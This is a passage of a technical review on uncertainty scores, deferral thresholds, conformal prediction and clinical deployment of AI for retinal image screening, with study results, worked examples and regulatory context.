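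Entropy flagged a smaller share of EyePACS and Messidor photographs than of familiar ones. The choice of Singapore test images may partly explain this. About 64% of them showed referable disease, compared with 7% of the training images, so they may have been unusually difficult and raised the threshold.

Sample outliers also improved the retinopathy classifier's performance on unfamiliar data. When Nandy and colleagues included everyday photographs in the classifier's own training, its AUC rose by 0.019 to 0.027 on the three outside datasets and stayed the same on the Singapore images.

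Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images*, compared an evidential model directly with most of the alternatives. They trained models on 2,343 OCT slices showing healthy eyes or one of three forms of AMD. The unfamiliar test images were 295 slices showing macular oedema from diabetes, blocked retinal veins or Stargardt disease (an inherited condition). They also tested the models on 216 fundus photographs. The table shows the AUC for separating each unfamiliar group from 505 familiar slices.

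| Model and score | Unfamiliar diseases | Fundus photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, entropy | 0.706 | 0.614 |
| Evidential, *u* | 0.647 | 0.644 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 0.715 | 0.825 |
| Test-time augmentation, entropy | 0.714 | 0.976 |
| Ensemble of 20 networks, entropy | 0.717 | 0.991 |
| Softmax, cosine distance | 0.851 | 0.994 |
| Evidential, cosine distance | 0.817 | 0.996 |
| Softmax with reject class, reject probability | 0.935 | 0.671 |
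| Softmax with reject class, cosine distance | 0.911 | 0.992 |

The evidential score did worse than ordinary entropy on unfamiliar diseases and little better on fundus photographs. By contrast, UIOS, which was trained on fundus photographs, flagged nearly every OCT scan. Evidential training therefore does not reliably produce high uncertainty, even for a different kind of image.

Cosine distance detected unfamiliar diseases much better than *u* in the same evidential model (0.817 against 0.647). The network's features evidently contained information about unfamiliarity that its final evidence values did not reflect. Mahalanobis distance, however, reached only 0.656 with the softmax model, perhaps because the features did not follow the normal distribution it assumes.

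Araújo and colleagues used only four sample images of each unfamiliar disease for the reject class in the table. With eight, its AUC on those diseases rose to 0.964. The sample and test images showed the same diseases, which made the test easier. Training with Stargardt images alone did not improve detection of the other two diseases. The reject probability also did poorly on fundus photographs, which were not among the samples.

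The pattern may have arisen because the model learned to treat fluid in the retina as a sign of wet AMD, the only training category that had it. Macular oedema and blocked veins also cause fluid, so a few examples of either would have taught the model that fluid could mean something else. Stargardt disease does not usually cause fluid, so its images could not correct the mistake.

### Recognising ungradable photographs

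In the AIROGS challenge, 14 teams had to detect glaucoma and recognise ungradable photographs, although the training set contained no ungradable ones. In the test set, de Vente and colleagues included 1,554 ungradable photographs, which made up 13.8% of that set but only 1.4% of the whole collection. A real screening programme would therefore probably see a much smaller share than the test set did.

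The three best teams all relied on whether software could find the optic disc, where most signs of glaucoma appear. One of them had the highest AUC for recognising ungradable photographs, at 0.99. Its warning score combined the disc detector's confidence with the output of a second classifier, which the team had trained on 600 poor photographs hand-picked from the gradable ones. At 97% specificity, the score found 90% of ungradable photographs, compared with 95% for human graders.

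The general uncertainty methods ranked lower overall. The evidential entry and an ensemble tied for 11th place. An entry using Monte Carlo dropout came 13th, although it came fourth on its yes-or-no decisions about gradability. The overall ranking also counted accuracy on glaucoma, and the teams used different networks and image sizes, so the ranking can't show which uncertainty score was best. It does suggest that a check designed for the optic disc works well for glaucoma.

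*Deep Dirichlet Uncertainty for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection of Eye Fundus Photographs* (Araújo, Aresta and Bogunović, 2022), by the team behind the evidential entry, makes a cleaner comparison between softmax and evidential versions of the same network. The researchers covered the part of each test photograph that had most influenced the model, usually the optic disc. The AUC for recognising the covered photographs was 0.90 for the evidential model and 0.88 for softmax.

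When the team instead covered the corresponding area on the opposite side of the image from top to bottom, the evidential model's AUC fell to 0.506. Its score therefore depended on the disc being hidden, not just on part of the image being blank. On the challenge's real ungradable photographs, the evidential model again had an AUC of 0.90, but the team did not report a softmax result.

### Evidential scores against simpler ones

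These studies do not show that *u* is generally better than simpler scores. It was slightly better than softmax at recognising covered optic discs and worse at recognising unfamiliar diseases on OCT. In both the UIOS study and the tests by Tan and Wang, *u* did better than an ordinary classifier's score on some unfamiliar images and worse on others.

Evidential training did not consistently improve the diagnoses either. Rashidisabet (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Informed Glaucoma*, compared softmax and Dirichlet models on two external glaucoma datasets. The models' AUCs were almost the same on the first (0.785 and 0.786), but softmax did better on the second (0.602 against 0.543).

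The strongest argument for *u* is that it needs only one run of the network, while an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or test-time augmentation needs several. But the top softmax probability, entropy and cosine distance also need only one run. Cosine distance has the strongest result here for recognising unfamiliar diseases without sample outliers, but that result comes from a single research group, and the study did not test whether the score flags wrong diagnoses at a new hospital.

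The missing experiment would compare softmax and evidential versions of the same network at an unseen hospital, with each deferring the same number of patients. A developer who already has an evidential model could start by comparing its uncertainty score, top probability and cosine distance on labelled images from the new clinic, which is simpler because it doesn't require training another model.

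## Setting the threshold and handling flagged images in a clinic

A clinic needs a cut-off before it can use an uncertainty score to defer images. Developers usually choose it using images from their own hospitals, as Wang and colleagues did for UIOS. Scores can shift with the camera, so at a new hospital the same cut-off may defer too many images, let too many errors through, or both.

### The same cut-off at three hospitals

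Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and the hospital's doctors have time to read 150. The hospital sets the cut-off to send them the 150 most uncertain images, which contain 70 of the errors. The other 30 errors remain among the 850 accepted images, an error rate of 3.5%. Sending the doctors 150 images at random would catch about 15 errors.

The table shows what might happen if two other hospitals used the same cut-off on 1,000 images each.

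| | Original hospital | New camera raises the scores | New camera causes errors without raising the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images deferred | 150 | 400 | 150 |
| Errors in total | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors deferred | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Errors accepted | 30 | 10 | 120 |
| Error rate among accepted images | 3.5% | 1.7% | 14.1% |

At the second hospital, few wrong answers are accepted, but the doctors have time to review only 150 of the 400 deferred images. At the third, the workload is exactly what the doctors expected, so they have no reason to suspect that one accepted answer in seven is wrong. The OCT version of UIOS failed in much the same way on the RETOUCH scans.

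A hospital can set its own cut-off without labels by running the model on its recent images and deferring the 15% with the highest scores. This would solve the second hospital's workload problem. It would not help the third hospital, where the cut-off already defers 15% of images, because a hospital can use unlabelled scores to control workload but not safety.

*RetiDual-Select* (Han and De Wilde, 2026) tested whether a cut-off still works when image quality falls. The study used clean OCT validation images to choose a cut-off that aimed for at most 2% errors among accepted images. It then applied the cut-off to test images from two public datasets, first clean and then altered in 15 ways: blur, noise, low contrast, low brightness and file compression, each at three levels.

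| | Kermany-4 | OCT-C8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images accepted | 94.3% | 92.4% |
| Errors among accepted clean images | 1 of 913 (0.1%) | 35 of 2,584 (1.4%) |
| Alterations that met the 2% target | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The cut-off may have done better on Kermany-4 because that dataset is easier. The error rate there could rise 18-fold before passing 2%, but on OCT-C8 it could rise only slightly. These alterations were also artificial, so the test can't show how the cut-off would work with a different scanner.

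### Checking a sample of accepted images

To measure safety, a hospital needs some labels of its own. It can take a random sample of accepted images and ask specialists to diagnose them without seeing the model's answers. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* images is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of finding no errors in 300 accepted images would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A hospital that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If it finds one error, this upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and if it finds three, to about 2.6%.

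The 300 images should come from 300 different patients, because a model that misreads one of a patient's eyes is more likely to misread the other. The hospital would also have to repeat the check after changing its camera or updating the software.

A model can have a low overall error rate and still miss diseased eyes. If 5% of the 300 patients have referable disease, the sample contains only about 15 diseased eyes. Even if the model gets all 15 right, the hospital can conclude only that it misses fewer than about 18% of such eyes. To bring that limit below 5%, the hospital would need 59 diseased eyes with no misses, which would take about 1,200 accepted images. It could reach 59 sooner by adding images of patients already known to have the disease, but their disease may be easier to see.

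### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses labelled images to choose a cut-off, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses, which should contain the right one at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. For retinopathy grades, one common version works like this:

1. The developer sets aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
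2. For each one, the developer computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave the correct grade.
3. The developer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the acceptable share of misses, such as 0.10.
4. For a new image, the set includes every grade whose own score is no higher than the cut-off.

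With 366 calibration images and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 331st score. If that score is 0.85, each set includes every grade with a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if a new photograph has probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.05 for grades 0 to 4, its set contains grades 2 and 3.

The guarantee is that, for a new image *X* with true grade *Y* and prediction set *C(X)*,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

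The guarantee holds if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. The new image's score for its true grade is then equally likely to have any of the 367 ranks among all the scores, so the chance that it falls within the first 331 is 331/367, or 90.2%. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor model will produce larger sets.

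A clinic that refers patients from grade 2 upwards could use the sets to decide which images need a human reader. It would refer a patient whose set is grades 2 and 3, reassure one whose set is grades 0 and 1, and send the photograph to a reader if the set is grades 1 and 2.

The coverage guarantee holds on average across all patients, not within each group. If 5% of patients have severe disease, a method could omit the correct grade from all of their prediction sets and still reach 90% coverage overall.

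The guarantee also fails if the new hospital's images differ from the calibration set. Suppose a new camera lowers the probability the model gives to the correct grade, so that 30% of images score above 0.85 instead of 10%. The sets would then contain the correct grade only 70% of the time.

A change in how common each diagnosis is can have the same effect. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows both failures on CAMELYON17, a dataset of tissue images. Coverage met its target on familiar images but not on images from a different source. It also became unreliable when the researchers resampled the familiar images to change the mix of labels.

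Some shifts can be corrected by weighting the calibration scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a weighted version of conformal prediction for covariate shift, in which the images change but the diagnosis for any given image does not. If older patients make up 20% of the calibration set but 60% of a clinic's patients, each older patient's score counts three times and each younger patient's counts half. Weighting can't correct for a different grading rule, and it helps little if no calibration image resembles those from the new camera.

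Another method, by Gibbs and colleagues, adjusts the cut-off for each new image. But *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that developers must specify in advance what kinds of shift to expect, and that the method's prediction sets were much larger than necessary.

### Conformal sets for retinopathy grades

In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) tested the guarantee on unfamiliar retinal datasets. They trained several networks on 2,930 APTOS photographs, used 366 others for calibration, and tested the prediction sets on another 366 from APTOS, 455 from IDRiD and 1,744 from Messidor-2.

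They compared several ways of building the sets. The simplest, LAC, is the version described above. APS adds grades in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches the cut-off. Both can produce sets that skip a grade, such as grades 1 and 3, which are hard to interpret. The researchers' ordinal method starts with the most likely grade and keeps adding the more probable of the two grades next to the set, so its sets never have gaps.

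The table shows the results for EfficientNet-B0, a small image network, with a 90% target.

| Method | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Coverage, severe disease in IDRiD | Average grades per set, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.39 |
| APS | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.65 |
| Ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.87 |

All three methods met the target on APTOS and missed it by a wide margin on IDRiD. Severe disease made up about 5% of the APTOS training images but 18% of IDRiD, and LAC left the correct grade out of its prediction set for more than two-thirds of the severe IDRiD cases. Both the cameras and the mix of grades differed between the datasets, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the shortfall.

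The ordinal method's higher overall coverage seems to come from its larger sets. With ResNet-50, ordinal sets built for a 90% target averaged 2.47 grades and covered 85.8% of IDRiD images. LAC sets built for a 95% target were almost the same size, at 2.44 grades, and covered 86.9%.

The ordinal sets' advantage for severe disease is harder to explain by set size alone. At the 95% target, ResNet-50's ordinal sets covered 94.5% of severe cases and its APS sets covered 75.0%, although the ordinal sets were only slightly larger (3.03 grades against 2.89). Severe disease is grade 3, so any ordinal set that contains grades 2 and 4 must also contain grade 3. The method did not help with grade 4, which has no grade above it.

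This advantage may matter less for screening, because a clinic would refer a patient whose set was grades 2 and 4 just as it would one whose set was grades 2, 3 and 4. The dangerous sets contain only grades 0 and 1 for an eye with referable disease, and coverage does not distinguish these from other misses. A set of three grades out of five also leaves most of the decision to the human reader.

The researchers tested a different type of network, a vision transformer, on Messidor-2 over five training runs. With a 90% target, average coverage was 63.2% for APS and 67.6% for the ordinal method. The standard deviations between runs were 13 and 18 points, so a clinic could not have predicted the coverage of a single run from the average. Different grading standards may explain some of the loss of coverage, because a panel graded the Messidor-2 images and resolved disagreements, whereas a single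 clinician graded each APTOS image.

A hospital could restore the guarantee by calibrating on labelled images from its own patients, as long as its later patients resembled them. This would take about as much labelling as the check of 300 accepted images, but the hospital would have to draw these images at random from all patients, including those the model would defer.

### Using a second model before a person

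A second model might resolve some doubtful images before they reach a doctor. RetiDual-Select, Han and De Wilde's system, runs two models on every OCT slice. One is RETFound, and the other is the image network from MedSigLIP, a model trained on many kinds of medical images and text. The system makes three decisions:

1. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each diagnosis and rescales the results to sum to one. This "product of experts" is the default answer.
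2. A small classifier called the gate estimates which model is more reliable for this image and proposes an alternative answer that gives it more weight. Another classifier, the harm guard, estimates the risk that the alternative would replace a correct default with a wrong answer. If the risk is high, the system keeps the default.
3. A separate score decides whether to accept the chosen answer or send the image to a person.

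Suppose RETFound gives a disease a probability of 0.7 and MedSigLIP gives it 0.4, with "normal" as the only alternative. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.28 for disease and 0.18 for normal, and dividing 0.28 by their sum gives a default disease probability of 0.61. If the gate gives MedSigLIP 80% of the weight, the probability falls to 0.46 and the diagnosis changes to normal.

The gate had little room to improve accuracy on clean images. Both models were right on 95.0% of Kermany-4 images and 91.8% of OCT-C8 images, and the default answer was at least as accurate as the gate's on both datasets. The gate helped most when the researchers severely reduced the contrast. RETFound's accuracy then fell by about 40 points on Kermany-4 and 57 on OCT-C8, while MedSigLIP's fell by only two or three. The gate shifted weight to MedSigLIP, which raised accuracy 4.7 points above the default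 on Kermany-4 and 19.9 points above it on OCT-C8.

Without that one condition, the gate had roughly zero benefit on average. Rescaling the brightness of the low-contrast images also restored nearly all the lost accuracy, so a clinic with this problem would do better to correct the images first. On severely blurred OCT-C8 images, the gate favoured the wrong model and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. With a harm guard trained on altered images, the gate instead raised accuracy by 1.0 point.

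Agreement between two models also doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis is correct. If both give the same wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.9, multiplying their probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one raises it to 0.99. On clean OCT-C8 images, the product made 37 errors with a confidence of at least 0.95, while a plain average of the two models made five. Han and De Wilde therefore use a separate score to decide which images need review.

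The two datasets are not independent tests. Han and De Wilde found that 885 of the 2,797 OCT-C8 test images were exact copies of Kermany-4 images. At least 724 OCT-C8 test images came from patients who also had images in the training or validation sets, which may have inflated accuracy on OCT-C8. The main findings about the gate stayed the same when the researchers removed either group of images.

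### Rejected photographs in Thailand and India

Deferral helps patients only if somebody reads the deferred images in time. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when 11 clinics in Thailand used Google's retinopathy model. The researchers watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work.

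Before the clinics had the model, nurses sent photographs to a specialist, usually at another site. Beede and colleagues report that the nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically got results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days.

According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. But Google had designed it to reject poor photographs, and it rejected more than a fifth of those it received. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours.

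Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses thought some of these photographs showed no sign of disease, and a remote specialist might have been able to read them. Patients who can't take another day off work or travel to the appointment may never get a result. A model that rejects many images could therefore leave disease undetected even if it correctly classifies every image it accepts.

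The clinics could have reduced this problem by sending rejected photographs to a remote reader first and asking patients to travel only if the reader could not grade them. Google's team considered letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that a model performed about as well as retina specialists in community screening, but still advises large programmes to plan for workflow and local conditions.

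A quality check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested software on 686 eyes at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders called 50 of the images ungradable, but the software rejected only four of those and would have given results for the other 46. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the software rejected none of those 21.

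### Uncertain OCT scans and specialist review

Two recent studies of diabetic macular oedema tested software with an "uncertain" category. In the first, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on OCT scans from Hong Kong and used it in a screening programme in Vietnam. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Xi, 2026) summarises the results. The model analysed 1,473 OCT volumes from 753 people as they came in and sent 64 uncertain cases to ophthalmologists. That is 4.3% of volumes if each case was one volume, or 8.5% of people if each case was one person.

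This deferral rate is low for a model used in another country. The model's sensitivity was 91.8% and its specificity 93.1%, but the summary gives an accuracy of 93.7%, which can't describe the same scans, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity. The programme used only one type of OCT device, so the study provides little evidence of how the uncertain category would work with a different scanner.

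The second study, *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), included a randomised trial, but the researchers first ran their system in "silent mode" at a Hong Kong hospital, where its answers did not affect patients' care. The system flagged 86 of 1,200 scans as ungradable and another 49 as uncertain, so about 11% would have needed a person's attention. A hospital could also run a product in silent mode to measure its own workload and error rate before relying on it.

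The trial enrolled 276 patients whose fundus photographs suggested macular oedema. Normally, all of them would see a specialist. In one group, the decision to refer also used the system's reading of an OCT scan. Unnecessary referrals made up 24.1% of all referrals in this group and 69.1% in the other. These rates imply that the new process would refer about 40 of every 100 suspected cases instead of all 100.

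The new process missed no cases of macular oedema. The paper gives the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity as 100% to 100%, but a trial of this size is too small to support such a precise estimate. If the group had between 40 and 80 affected eyes, finding no missed cases would still be consistent with a true miss rate of 4% to 7%. Retina Today points out that the trial did not directly test the effect on clinics' workload, because all the patients eventually saw a specialist for ethical reasons.

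Deferral may also help with treatment decisions. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* compared software with clinicians' decisions about whether to re-treat leaking vessels under the retina. Agreement was highest on scans where the software was certain enough to make a recommendation. Clinicians also had the patients' histories, which the software lacked, so some disagreements may not have been errors by either.

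### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised three systems, LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, to detect diabetic retinopathy and macular oedema, according to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*. The federal regulation for retinal diagnostic software, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires manufacturers to describe how the camera affects performance and to set minimum camera specifications. Their clinical data must show how much results vary with the operator and the camera. They must also train users to take good photographs and warn them about anything that lowers image quality.

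The FDA's authorisation can be specific to a camera. It first authorised LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, for use with the Topcon NW400.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires a device to be safe when combined with the equipment it is meant to work with, and requires the manufacturer to state any restrictions on those combinations. Manufacturers must also keep collecting performance data after the device goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds rules for high-risk systems, but they will apply to medical devices no earlier than August 2027.

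These American and European device rules apply mainly to manufacturers. They don't require a clinic to label a sample of its own accepted images before it starts using a product, so a clinic that wants to know its local error rate will usually have to arrange the check itself.
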